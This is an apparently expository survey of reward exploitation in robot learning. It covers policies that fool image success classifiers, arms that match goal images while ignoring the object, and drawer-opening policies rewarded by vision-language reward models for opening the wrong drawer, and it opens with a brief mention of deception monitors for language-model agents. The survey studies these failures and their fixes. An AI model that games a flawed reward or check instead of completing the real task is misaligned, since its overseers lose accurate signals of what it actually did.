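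Li and colleagues object that methods of this kind require people to specify belief states by hand, which doesn't suit open-ended tasks. They instead train a monitor for language-model agents that reads the full record of what the agent did and reports deception. A separate verifier checks the monitor's claims.

On a physical robot, both approaches lack the ball's true position. A monitor has no full record to check, and assigning a hover a value of 0 is little use if the program can't distinguish a hover from a grasp. Lang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the learning system the complete state, which is reasonable in a simulator, but a robot with one camera would have to estimate it.

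Zolnouri and Cayci analyse that case mathematically in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026). Their program estimates the state from past observations and actions. This can help when two situations look identical now but began differently, as when earlier frames show the hand stopping short of the ball. However, the program's model of how the world behaves is imperfect, and its errors carry over into the learned reward. Collecting more human comparisons reduces the error from having too few of them, but not the error from misjudging the state.

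## Success classifiers trained on example photographs

OpenAI's hovering hand fooled its evaluators because the video lacked information they needed. A success classifier can accept a failure even when the image plainly shows it, because its training photographs cover only some of the scenes a robot can produce. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied this problem in 2018 and 2019, found that policies trained against a fixed classifier did badly, and developed two remedies. It attributed the failures to policies exploiting the classifier, but its evidence for that is much stronger in one simulated task than on the physical robot.

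### From photographs to a reward

A success classifier needs images of the finished task, which the user supplies, and images of failure, which must come from another source. In the simplest version, the classifier trains on these images once, then stays fixed while the policy trains with log p(success | image) as its reward.

In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) give this reward a precise meaning by treating success as an event that may happen at any step of a rollout, and the classifier's output as the probability that it has happened. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, a policy that maximises the total reward, apart from a bonus for varied actions, maximises the estimated probability that the event happens at every step. The researchers call this the ALL query. In their alternative, the ANY query, the policy maximises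 the probability that the event happens at least once.

Suppose the classifier rates a rollout's three images at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The ALL query gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.01. The ANY query gives 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.92. ANY suits tasks such as reaching a place, where it doesn't matter when the robot arrives, but one wrongly rated image can make the whole rollout count as a success. Under ALL, the policy has to keep producing the misleading image, which an arm can do by staying still.

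### Where the photographs run out

If the classifier trains on equal numbers of successes and failures, its ideal output for an image x is

p(success | x) = q₊(x) / (q₊(x) + q₋(x))

where q₊ is how common the image is among the successes and q₋ is how common it is among the failures. An image nine times as common among the successes should get 0.9. For an image that appears in neither group, the formula gives 0/0. The data then don't determine an answer, and the output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

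In the 2018 experiments, the failure images came from a policy that acted at random. A random arm mostly twitches near its starting position and seldom moves anything, so these images cover a small part of what the arm can do. The classifier will probably be accurate at the beginning of reinforcement learning, when the policy's images still resemble those failures. As the policy changes, it reaches scenes unlike any in the classifier's examples. The policy learns to avoid the unfamiliar scenes that get low ratings and repeat those that get high ones, so it drifts towards scenes that the classifier rates too highly.

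A policy can exploit even a classifier with a low error rate. Suppose the arm can produce 1,000 kinds of scene that are missing from the photographs, and the classifier wrongly gives 5 of them a success score above 0.99. A random check of those scenes would show an error rate of about 0.5%. But the policy needs only one of the five, and if that one is easier to reach than the real goal, the policy will probably find it first.

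Xu and Denil (2019) call such errors reward delusions in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*. They illustrate this with a reward model that fits every labelled state but vastly overestimates the reward across a large region with no labels. Singh (2019) concludes in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, a blog post about the Berkeley work, that the failure examples would have to cover every state the robot might visit. A user can't photograph all of these in advance, partly because nobody knows which odd poses the robot will find during training.

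### The Pusher, the Ant and the Maze

Fu and colleagues compared a fixed classifier with their method, VICE, on three simulated tasks. In Pusher, a robot arm with seven joints had to push a cylinder to a goal position. In Ant, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 m from its start. In Maze, a moving point had to reach a location seen from above. They also trained policies on the true outcome, with a reward of 1 inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere.

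Singh's doctoral thesis, *Real World Robot Learning* (2021), reprints the results. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five trials (lower is better), with the spread in brackets.

| Task and query | Fixed classifier | VICE | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher, ALL | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |
| Pusher, ANY | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.11 (0.01) | same runs |
| Ant, ALL | 2.71 (0.75) | 0.64 (0.32) | 1.61 (1.35) |
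| Ant, ANY | 3.93 (1.56) | 0.62 (0.55) | same runs |
| Maze, ALL | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Maze, ANY | 0.37 (0.21) | 0.23 (0.15) | same runs |

With the fixed classifier and the ANY query, the Ant finished further from the goal on average than it started. The Ant's observations were joint angles and coordinates, so this result shows that learned rewards can fail without a camera, not that a camera was fooled. The Maze used images, but its results varied so much between trials that the fixed classifier's disadvantage could be partly luck.

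Pusher is the most useful of the three because its results hardly varied, the fixed classifier did equally badly with both queries, and the observations included 64 × 64 pixel images. The observations also included joint angles and velocities, so the classifier may not have relied on the images alone.

On the project page, Fu and colleagues report that the fixed-classifier policy in the Pusher task maximised its reward "to its limit" without reaching the goal. The reward, log p, can't exceed 0, so the classifier gave success a probability near 1 while the cylinder was in the wrong place.

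### Using the policy's own images as failures

VICE keeps the failure examples up to date. It starts with an untrained classifier and policy, then repeats three steps. The policy collects new images, the classifier trains to separate them from the user's success images, and the policy trains on the updated reward. Every image from the policy counts as a failure, so nobody has to label failures.

If D is the classifier's output, the reward in VICE is log D − log(1 − D). With the ideal classifier, this equals log(q₊/q₋), where q₋ now describes the policy's own images. If the policy finds a strange arm pose that the classifier rates at 0.99, and the pose fills 60% of its images, the next round of training pushes the rating towards 0 because none of the user's images contain the pose. The policy then has to find another way to earn reward. A real goal scene that is five times as common in the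 user's images as in the policy's gets a D of 5/6 and a reward of about 1.6. If the policy learns to produce the goal scene as often as it appears in the user's images, D falls to 1/2 and the reward to 0, still far above the reward for an obvious failure.

This works less well against occlusion. Suppose a quarter of the user's images show a gripper that completely hides the ball it is holding. A policy that only hovers in front of the ball produces only images that look like these, so the classifier's output D is 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2, and the reward is about −1.4. Visible grasps score much higher, so training pushes the policy towards them. But if the policy then hovers in a quarter of its images and visibly grasps the ball in the rest, its images match the user's exactly, and the classifier has no basis for penalising the hovers. A user could avoid this by taking success photographs only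 when the ball is visible. Real grasps that hide the ball would then score badly too, but this does little harm if the robot can also grasp it visibly.

VICE also labels the policy's successes as failures. An ideal classifier can tolerate this, but a real network may learn to use unimportant differences once the important ones have disappeared. Xu and Denil describe this problem in a closely related method, generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a network to distinguish a policy's behaviour from an expert's. Once the policy becomes competent, the network can still separate the two by irrelevant details such as lighting, and it then gives everything the policy does a low reward. VICE trains its classifier in much the same way, so a change of lighting after the user took the photographs could cause the same problem.

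Xu and Denil suggest treating the policy's images as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. If a share η of them are successes, a simple subtraction estimates the classifier's errors on the failures:

(1 − η) × error on failures = share of policy images accepted − η × share of known successes accepted

Suppose the classifier accepts 40% of the policy's images and 90% of the known successes, and η, the fraction of the policy's images that show real success, is 0.3. Real successes should account for 0.3 × 0.9, or 27 percentage points of the 40. The other 13 points are false positives, and since failures make up 70% of the images, the classifier wrongly accepts about 19% of them. Training can reduce this error rate without anyone labelling a failure. However, the calculation requires a value for η and assumes that the policy's successes resemble the user's examples, which is false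 when the robot succeeds in an unusual way.

Xu and Denil also use the same technique to protect a reward model that has already been trained. A second network estimates whether an image lies in the region where the reward model is reliable, and the policy receives no reward outside that region. A strange pose then receives no reward even if its score from the reward model is high. They report large improvements from both uses, in experiments that included two robot manipulation tasks with camera input.

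Labelling the policy's rollouts by hand avoids mistaking successes for failures, but it takes time and still doesn't guarantee an accurate classifier. *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* describes a 2024 classifier for recognising folded socks, trained on 200 successful demonstrations and roughly 700 hand-labelled rollouts. Its validation error was about 15%.

Both approaches remained in use after the Berkeley experiments. *SERL* (2024), a software package for reinforcement learning on robots, uses log p as a reward and lets users train the classifier either on chosen examples or with VICE.

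### Asking about the highest-scoring image

VICE removes the need for failure images but requires many success images. Fu and colleagues used 500 for the Ant task, 1,000 for Maze and 10,000 for Pusher. Collecting thousands of success images on a physical robot would take a lot of work, so Singh and colleagues started with about 80 and added more labels during training. Their program shows the user images from the robot's recent experience, and the user answers whether the task is done in each one. They call this method reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), and they call it VICE-RAQ when it is combined with VICE.

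Singh and colleagues ask about the image with the highest rating because a policy exploits false positives. A program designed to learn as much as possible from each question would usually ask about images rated near 0.5 instead, since it can't predict those answers.

If the classifier rates one image at 0.99 and another at 0.5, their rewards are about −0.01 and −0.69, so the policy is already moving towards the first. If the first image shows a failure, a "no" from the user removes the false positive that the policy was moving towards. If it shows a real success, a "yes" adds a success example, which is valuable when there are only 80. An answer about the second image would also improve the classifier, but it wouldn't change the policy's current target.

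*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) points out that rejecting some images of a finished task does less harm than accepting images of an unfinished one, because the policy can still learn from the successes the classifier accepts. Asking about the top-rated image therefore focuses a small number of questions on the more harmful error. But the method is unlikely to ask about a real success rated 0.01, so it can overlook an unfamiliar way of doing the task.

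A question helps only if the user can answer it correctly. The user sees a camera image, as OpenAI's evaluators did, and could mistake a hovering gripper for a grasp. That mistake would give the classifier a false example of success and might undo VICE's protection. Asking to see the object from another side first would be safer, but each question would take longer to answer.

### Three tasks on a physical arm

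Singh and colleagues tested four ways of training the classifier on a Sawyer robot arm. The arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box without creasing it, or put a book into any empty slot on a shelf. Each task started with about 80 success images. The table shows the percentage of 10 trials in which each trained policy succeeded.

| Classifier training | Pushing | Draping | Placing the book |
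|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RAQ | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| VICE | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| VICE-RAQ | 100 | 100 | 100 |

According to Singh's blog post, VICE-RAQ learned to push the mug in just over an hour of robot time with 25 questions. Draping and book placing each took less than four hours and fewer than 75 questions.

Ten trials are enough to distinguish a success rate of 0% from one of 100%, but not to measure either precisely. The standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 69% to 100% for a policy that succeeds in all ten trials, 0% to 31% for one that never succeeds, and about 26% to 88% for one that succeeds in six.

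Repeated trials of one policy also don't show how often training would produce a policy that good. The researchers trained with five random seeds (different random starting points for the same program) in the simulated experiments, and the results of both RAQ and VICE varied considerably between seeds. RAQ did better at pushing and VICE did better with the book, but this may reflect chance as much as any difference between the tasks. VICE-RAQ's advantage over the fixed classifier is more convincing because it appears in all three tasks.

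### Whether the classifier was fooled

The Berkeley researchers attribute the fixed classifier's failures to the policy exploiting it. A success rate of 0% is consistent with that explanation, but also with a policy that never found any behavior the classifier rewarded.

Singh and colleagues ran simulated experiments on three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, opening a cabinet door by 45 degrees, and holding a tennis ball 20 cm above a table. For comparison, they also trained policies on a sparse reward, which depends only on whether the robot has completed the task. On the harder tasks, policies trained on this reward failed on most seeds too. A policy can't fool a reward that comes from the simulator's record of success, so those runs must have failed for another reason.

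The most likely reason is that the policy rarely or never succeeded by chance. Suppose an untrained policy completes a task once in 1,000 rollouts and training lasts 500 rollouts. In 61% of training runs, the robot would never succeed, so the true reward would be the same in every rollout and training would have nothing to reinforce.

A good classifier can avoid this difficulty by giving partial credit. As a mug approaches the coaster, p might rise from 0.05 to 0.2 and then 0.6, and the reward would rise from −3.0 to −1.6 and then −0.5. In his thesis, Singh says this smoothness partly explains why VICE often outperformed training on the true outcome. It also weakens the evidence that policies exploited the classifier on the physical arm. VICE-RAQ could have succeeded because it stopped the policy from exploiting false positives, or because its classifier gave better guidance on the way to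 the goal. A fixed classifier that rated every image near zero would give almost no guidance, and the robot would fail without fooling the classifier.

On the draping task, changing how the classifier trained raised success from 0% to 100%, whether the change was VICE, RAQ or both. The fixed classifier therefore probably caused the failure, but it's unclear whether it gave high scores to the wrong images or useless scores to all of them.

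The classifier's ratings during failed rollouts would show which of the two happened. High ratings would mean that the policy found false positives, while low ratings would mean that it never found anything the classifier rated highly. For the simulated Pusher, Fu and colleagues report that the reward reached its limit without the task being completed, which is direct evidence of exploitation. Training on the true outcome also left the cylinder closer to the goal, at an average distance of 0.17, compared with 0.25 when training on the classifier. According to the project page, a policy can learn the task from this true reward, but much more slowly than with VICE. Pusher therefore has a version of the comparison group that Luo and colleagues later used. The published success rates for the physical arm don't show which of the two happened there.

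### The one described pose

Singh's blog post comes closest to documenting a pose that causes a false positive. In a video, a robot arm is supposed to push a green object onto a red marker while the classifier's success probability is shown on screen. The probability reaches 1.0 although the robot hasn't solved the task. Singh explains that the policy exploited the classifier by moving the arm "in a peculiar way" that the classifier's failure examples didn't include.

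The video counts as a perception shortcut if the classifier judged from images. It resembles the simulated Pusher task, although Singh doesn't identify the experiment. He also doesn't say how many runs ended this way or describe the pose further. A peculiar pose could mean that the arm was between the camera and the object, but it could also mean that the arm was stretched out to one side with everything in view, which would be an ordinary failure to extrapolate.

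No published description of this work reports an arm hiding the object. The 2019 paper and its appendix don't describe any false-positive pose, and the VICE project page says that the classifier's reward was maximal but doesn't explain what the arm did. These experiments are evidence that policies can exploit image classifiers, but they aren't a second example of occlusion alongside OpenAI's hand.

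A separate project from the same year, *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), does report exploitation on physical robots. Policies trained on early reward models "often" exploited high rewards for undesired behaviour. A person then annotated some of these episodes, and the researchers retrained the reward model and trained a new policy. They typically needed two or three rounds per task before the reward predictions were satisfactory. Their description of this procedure also omits what the robots did to earn the false rewards.

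## Goal images matched by the arm instead of the object

A goal-image reward needs only one example image, whereas a success classifier needs dozens or thousands. However, that image usually shows the robot as well as the object. *ROLL* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) shows a policy in simulated puck-pushing tasks that moved the arm to its position in the goal image and ignored the puck. Most of the camera image then matched the goal, although the task wasn't done.

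### Counting wrong pixels

The simplest goal-image reward compares two images pixel by pixel. Suppose the arm covers 900 pixels of an 84-by-84-pixel image and the puck covers 40. A misplaced puck makes about 80 pixels wrong, 40 where the puck should be and 40 where it is. By the same count, a misplaced arm makes about 1,800 pixels wrong.

| Scene | Wrong pixels |
|---|---|
| Arm and puck both misplaced | 1,880 |
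| Only the puck in place | 1,800 |
| Only the arm in place | 80 |
| Both in place | 0 |

Moving only the arm into place removes 96% of the pixel error. Matching both the arm and the puck still scores best, but the policy collects reward at every step, and it has to keep the arm out of its final pose while it pushes. Suppose the arm can reach that pose in 5 steps, or push the puck into place in 20 steps and then reach the pose in 5 more. Summed over a 50-step rollout, going straight to the pose gives 13,000 wrong pixels, while pushing first gives 46,600. Pushing first earns more total reward only if the rollout lasts more than 470 steps.

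This conflict mostly disappears if the goal image shows the arm touching the puck at its destination, because a successful push then leaves both where the image shows them. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) note in *Know Thyself* that goal images usually have to show the robot in a plausible pose for finishing the task, and that such images are cumbersome to collect.

### Comparing compressed codes

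*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* rejects pixel distance because similar arrangements of objects can produce very different images. In the example above, the puck adds 80 pixels to the image difference whether it is 5 cm or 30 cm from its goal, so moving it slightly closer does not increase the reward.

The paper's alternative uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from it. The researchers chose a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a probability distribution instead of a single point. This gives distances between codes a probabilistic meaning, and rewards based on ordinary autoencoders often didn't produce meaningful behaviour. If z is the code of the current image and z_g the code of the goal image, the reward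 is

r = −‖z − z_g‖

On a physical arm, this method left the puck an average of 4.5 cm from its goal over 15 test rollouts, compared with 14.9 cm for a method that used raw images and pixel error. The two methods differed in more than the reward, but in a simulated pushing test that changed only the reward, the policy also learned faster with a reward based on codes than with one based on pixel error.

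Compression doesn't remove the arm. An autoencoder learns by reducing the error in its rebuilt images, and omitting the arm would increase that error far more than omitting the puck. The code is also very short. For the pushing tasks in *ROLL*, the whole-scene codes contained four or six numbers, and two coordinates each for the arm and the puck already take up four.

Even a code that weighted both objects equally could favor matching the arm over moving the puck. Suppose the robot loses 100 points per step for a misplaced arm and another 100 for a misplaced puck. With the same timings as before, it loses 5,500 points over 50 steps by going straight to the pose. If it pushes first, it loses 4,500 when the push works and 7,500 when it fails. Pushing is therefore worthwhile only if it works more than two-thirds of the time, which a policy early in training won't manage.

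The simulated pushing task in the 2018 work specified final positions for both the arm and the puck, and the evaluation counted both, so matching the arm was partly correct. It becomes a failure when the user cares only about the puck, which Wang and colleagues assume is usually the case.

### Planners that matched or hid the arm

The same bias had already appeared in robots that plan with a goal image. In *Visual Foresight*, Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict what the camera would see after a series of actions. The planner uses the network to test many such series and chooses the one whose predicted images score best. When the score was pixel error, the arm and its shadows dominated it, and a "common failure mode" was to match the arm's position in the goal image and disregard smaller objects. They don't report how often this happened.

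When Hu and colleagues used goal images that didn't show the robot, planners using pixel error tended to pull the arm back towards its base, because a visible arm contrasts with the background. In the example above, an arm in view would add 900 wrong pixels and a misplaced puck only 80. The robot improves the match with the goal image by hiding itself, which is a kind of occlusion trick in reverse.

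On a physical Franka arm, the planner using pixel error pushed the object to within 5 cm of its goal in 0 of 30 attempts. With the same prediction network but a score that ignored the robot's pixels, it succeeded in 22 of 30. The network had learned from videos of a different robot, which made the task equally harder in both conditions, so the change in score accounts for the improvement.

These planners search for a good series of actions at each step and don't learn from reward. Their failures show which behaviour scores well, but not whether reinforcement learning would find it.

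### Removing the arm from the reward

Hu and colleagues located the robot's pixels from its joint sensors and known shape. Wang and colleagues instead trained a network to recognise the robot. They recorded 2,000 images of the arm moving at random in an otherwise empty scene and fitted a statistical model of the background. Any pixel that differed from the background had to belong to the robot, so they could label the images automatically.

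To use the system, someone places an object in the scene. The program removes the background and the network removes the robot, leaving only the object's pixels. A second autoencoder compresses this segmented image, and the reward is the negative squared distance between its code and that of the segmented goal image. The policy still receives a code of the whole scene, because pushing a puck requires information about the arm's position.

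In the 100-point example, a rollout now loses 5,000 points if the puck stays where it is, whatever the arm does, and 2,000 if a push works. A failed push that leaves the puck just as far from its goal loses no more points than doing nothing, so the policy can practise pushing without an extra penalty.

The method assumes that the background doesn't change. Wang and colleagues also say that it needs no prior information about the object, but this claim needs some qualification. Their robot-recognition network had only seen scenes without objects, so they improved it by adding artificial distractors similar in shape to the test objects to the training images.

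### When the arm hides the puck

Removing the arm from the image creates a new problem when the arm covers the puck, because the segmented image is then empty and its code no longer indicates where the puck is. The program also draws practice goals from the codes that the second autoencoder has learned. If the puck is hidden in many of that autoencoder's training images, some of the goals will be nearly blank. A policy could match a blank goal by covering the puck with the arm, which would be a true occlusion shortcut. Wang and colleagues call such goals improper, but they don't report a policy exploiting one.

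Their remedy passes the object codes through a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that carries information forward from earlier frames. Because objects usually move smoothly and the arm rarely hides them for long, the LSTM can estimate a hidden puck's position from where the puck was before.

Simply training the LSTM to reproduce its input would teach it to reproduce blank frames as well. Wang and colleagues therefore add a matching loss, a penalty for letting occlusion change the code. The program picks a frame t from a recorded rollout of T frames and deletes some of the object's pixels. It then runs the LSTM on both the original and the altered rollout, giving the codes z and z*, and computes

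L = 1/(T − t + 1) × Σ ‖zᵢ − zᵢ*‖²

where the sum runs from frame t to the end. The penalty is zero only if the codes stay the same despite the missing pixels, and earlier frames are the main source of information for achieving that. The researchers apply a similar penalty to the second autoencoder, which has no memory, because they found that it made training more stable.

One test of the idea deleted 85% of the puck's pixels in one frame and found the unoccluded frame with the closest code. The puck's positions in the two frames differed by about 1 cm on average with the LSTM and the matching loss, 2.2 cm with the LSTM alone, and 3.1 cm with neither. This is a good result for a brief occlusion, but the test doesn't cover an arm that blocks the view for many frames while the puck slips away underneath, when an estimate based on earlier frames would be out of date.

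### What changed in the simulated tasks

The experiments used five tasks in the MuJoCo simulator: pushing a puck on an open table, pushing it around a hurdle in two different layouts, opening a door, and picking up an object. The comparison method was *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019), which computes reward from an encoding of the whole scene and practises rare goals more often. Wang and colleagues pretrained its autoencoder on the same scene images as their own and ran each method with six random seeds.

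Their method left the object much closer to its goal on four tasks and also learned faster. On door opening, the two methods performed about equally well, probably because the arm has to move with the door it is pulling, so matching the arm's position tends to put the door at the right angle too. Pong and colleagues had already reported a 95% success rate at opening a door with a physical robot, so a whole-scene code can work well when the arm and the object move together.

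Skew-Fit did especially badly on the two hurdle tasks, which Wang and colleagues added. In both, the goal images show the arm in the right-hand corridor and the puck in the left-hand one. To match the whole image, the arm would have to push the puck around the hurdle and then return without it within 50 steps. This makes the conflict between matching the arm and matching the puck unusually severe, so the size of the gap on these tasks is poor evidence of how large it usually is.

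The researchers then removed parts of their method on the hurdle task where the arm hides the puck most. Without the matching loss, the policy learned more slowly and its results varied widely between seeds. Without the LSTM as well, it learned very poorly, and with a whole-scene code in place of the object code, it didn't learn at all.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the object code also determines which goals the policy practises and how it receives them. Practice goals can matter a lot by themselves. Pong and colleagues found that earlier methods often proposed goals in which the puck hadn't moved from its starting position, and training on those goals gives a policy little incentive to touch it.

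### A misleading reward and a policy that follows it

Wang and colleagues have direct evidence that the whole-scene reward is misleading. For each of five tasks, they compared a set of camera images with one goal image and plotted the distance between codes against the object's true distance from its goal. The object codes tracked the true distance much more closely than the whole-scene codes did in all five tasks, but the test involved no training.

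Their evidence that a policy sought the look-alike is weaker. Their pictures show Skew-Fit rollouts in which the arm lines up with the goal image but the puck doesn't. In the main text, they write that this always happens when the goal image shows the arm and puck in different places, but in the caption they write "often", and they give no count. The simulator recorded the puck's true position, so the policy clearly failed at the task.

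The policy might have failed because pushing a puck around a hurdle is hard, not because ignoring the puck earned more reward. Wang and colleagues' own method learned the task from images, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A more direct test would be to score two sets of rollouts with the whole-scene reward, one with only the arm in place and one with only the puck in place. If the arm-only rollouts scored higher, the policy was following its reward. *ROLL* doesn't include that comparison, so it demonstrates a misleading reward but only illustrates a policy that appears to follow it.

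Wang and colleagues also did not train on a physical robot, which they say was because the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted their access to the laboratory. They tested only the segmentation on real images.

### What came afterwards

Later work mostly keeps the goal but specifies more precisely which object has to move. Ebert and colleagues had already let the user click on an object and its destination, then scored the predicted distance between those two points, so the arm's size no longer affected the score.

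In *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (2020), Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius give each object its own code, with separate entries for position and appearance, and reward the policy for one object at a time. They argue that a single code for the whole scene pushes a policy to move everything into place at once, which they found difficult to learn even with perfect information about the objects. *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels* (2024) describes a version of this reward for several camera views. The program finds the part of the current image that looks most like the goal object, measures its distance from the goal position, and averages that distance over the views.

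*Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (2025) still uses pixel error and calls it effective for simple tasks such as pressing a button. But when the task is to carry an object from A to B, planning with this score usually moves the robot directly to B. The planner therefore adds a second score from a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text), which identifies the object to pick up first and the obstacles to avoid.

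Other systems don't use goal images. In *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (2026), the user marks a point in the image to indicate an object or a destination, and the policy learns from human demonstrations, without a reward for matching a goal image. Newer reward models replace the goal image with a written instruction, so the arm's final pose no longer has to match anything, but the model has to identify from the text which object the robot should move.

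## Robots rewarded for opening the wrong drawer

With an instruction such as "open the middle drawer", the user doesn't need to provide a photo of the finished scene, but the reward model must identify which of several similar drawers the words refer to. Luo and colleagues trained simulated robots against two reward models that largely fail to distinguish them. After training, the robots opened the right drawer more often, but they also opened the wrong one more often.

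### How the two reward models produce a score

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) builds its reward model on Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters. The program takes eight frames from a rollout and places a special marker after each one. At each marker, the network computes a list of numbers that summarises the instruction and the frames so far. One small additional network uses this summary to estimate how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and another uses it to estimate the probability that the task is done.

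Successful demonstrations provide direct targets for both estimates. The progress target rises evenly to 1 over the demonstration, while the success target stays at 0 until the last frame, where it becomes 1. Failed attempts have no obvious progress value at each frame, so Robometer learns from them by comparison. Given two videos and one instruction, it predicts which video shows the task done better. Some pairs contrast a success with a failure at the same task, and others contrast a demonstration with a copy that runs partly backwards. Other pairs show two different tasks, and the instruction fits only one of them.

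The mismatched pairs should teach Robometer not to reward the wrong drawer. The video that doesn't fit the instruction gets a progress target of 0 at every frame, even if the robot performs a different task well. But the program draws these pairs from a huge dataset recorded with 21 kinds of robot. Most pairs presumably differ in the action, the objects and the room, so Robometer can reject the wrong video without learning to tell one drawer from another. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the same action on a different object in the same scene.

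RoboReward-8B, from *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), grades a whole rollout from 1 to 5. It is trained from an 8-billion-parameter model of the same Qwen3-VL family. A 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed, a 3 means good progress that violates a major requirement, and a 5 means the final scene meets every requirement. Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers created failures by giving existing videos new instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot, and a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short to produce unfinished attempts.

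Luo and colleagues turn these grades into a reward by averaging the five possible grades, each weighted by the probability the model assigns to it. They then subtract 1 and divide by 4, so an average grade of 4.8 becomes a reward of 0.95.

### The task and the comparison group

The simulated cabinet has an upper, a middle and a lower drawer, and the upper one starts partly open. The instruction is "open the middle drawer". A rollout succeeds if the middle drawer is at least 54 mm open at the end. A failed rollout counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm beyond its starting position. All remaining rollouts count as other failures.

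The robot uses a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a short series of arm movements. The initial policy learned from demonstrations, without a reward model. Luo and colleagues tried it eight times on each of 12 cabinet layouts. Among the layouts with two to six successes, they chose the one with the most, which had three. They then evaluated the policy on 512 fixed seeds, where it succeeded 88 times (17.2%), opened the wrong drawer 72 times (14.1%) and failed in some other way 352 times.

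Reinforcement learning adjusted all 251.7 million parameters of the network that refines the noise. Each of the five training runs used a different seed and consisted of 5,040 rollouts (40 iterations of 126). Robometer scored each rollout from a camera that the policy didn't use, and the reward was Robometer's final success probability.

Five control runs changed only the reward. To calculate it, the program read the middle drawer's final opening from the simulator and divided it by 54 mm, capping the result at 1. This true-outcome reward doesn't penalise opening the upper drawer, so if wrong-object failures grow much more under Robometer, the cause is that Robometer rewards them.

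### Both drawers open more often

The table shows the average change from the initial policy in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The last column counts every rollout that opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, including successes.

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 | +15.7 ± 3.8 |
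| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 | +14.7 ± 4.0 |
| True outcome | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 | +5.0 ± 4.6 |

After Robometer training, the robot succeeded in about 27% of rollouts and opened only the wrong drawer in about 25%. Wrong-object failures rose 9.2 points more than in the control runs, with an interval of ± 3.8 points.

Each of the five Robometer runs raised wrong-object failures by at least 9.2 points, while none of the five control runs raised them by more than 4.1. If the choice of reward made no difference, all 252 ways of dividing the ten runs into two groups of five would be equally likely. Only the actual division and the same division with the labels swapped separate the groups this completely, so the probability of such a result by chance is 2/252, or about 0.008. Luo and colleagues later added three runs for each reward, and each of the eight Robometer runs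 still had a larger increase than any of the eight control runs.

The 20 mm threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the gap between Robometer and the control runs stayed between 7.9 and 10.9 points when the researchers varied the threshold from 5 to 50 mm.

The rise in success under Robometer also overstates how well the robot learned to follow the instruction, because a rollout can succeed even if the robot opens the upper drawer too. Over all eight runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but about half of that increase came from rollouts that opened both drawers. Successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 in the control runs.

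RoboReward-8B increased wrong-object failures by a similar amount but improved success less. On the initial policy's rollouts, it gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average reward of 0.95 (a grade of 4.8). The average over all rollouts was 0.79, which implies that the other failures received a grade of about 3.9. The rewards therefore did not favor the middle drawer over the wrong one, and they only modestly favored opening either.

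Ending a rollout as soon as the reward model detects success doesn't solve the problem either. Liang and colleagues recommend ending it once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6 and basing the reward on Robometer's progress estimate. In three runs with a reward calculated this way, success rose by 5.7 points and wrong-object failures rose by 11.1. In a separate set of drawer rollouts, 89% of wrong-object failures exceeded the 0.6 threshold, but only 73% of successes did.

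Luo and colleagues also repeated the Robometer experiment with a different initial policy and cabinet layout. Wrong-object failures rose by 3.8 points, but fell by 1.6 points in three control runs. The repeat is a weaker independent test because the policy had already trained against both reward models. The researchers attribute the joint rise to which of the initial policy's rollouts score above average. They also report the same kind of failure in a cube-stacking task, and describe a change to the reward that prevents it.

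### The same policies on a physical robot

Luo and colleagues tested whether the behaviour carries over to hardware by running seven policies on a Franka Research 3 arm: the initial policy, three trained with Robometer and three trained on true outcomes. The physical cabinet matched the simulated one in size and position. The policies received no further training on the robot. A trial counted as a success if the robot opened the middle drawer at least 6 cm, and as a wrong-object failure if it did not succeed and pulled the upper drawer more than 2 cm past its starting mark.

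Each of the 120 rounds tested the initial policy, one of three Robometer policies and one of three true-outcome policies, in random order, so each trained policy had 40 trials.

| Policy | Trials | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 120 | 13 (10.8%) | 10 (8.3%) |
| After Robometer training | 120 | 21 (17.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| After true-outcome training | 120 | 24 (20.0%) | 12 (10.0%) |

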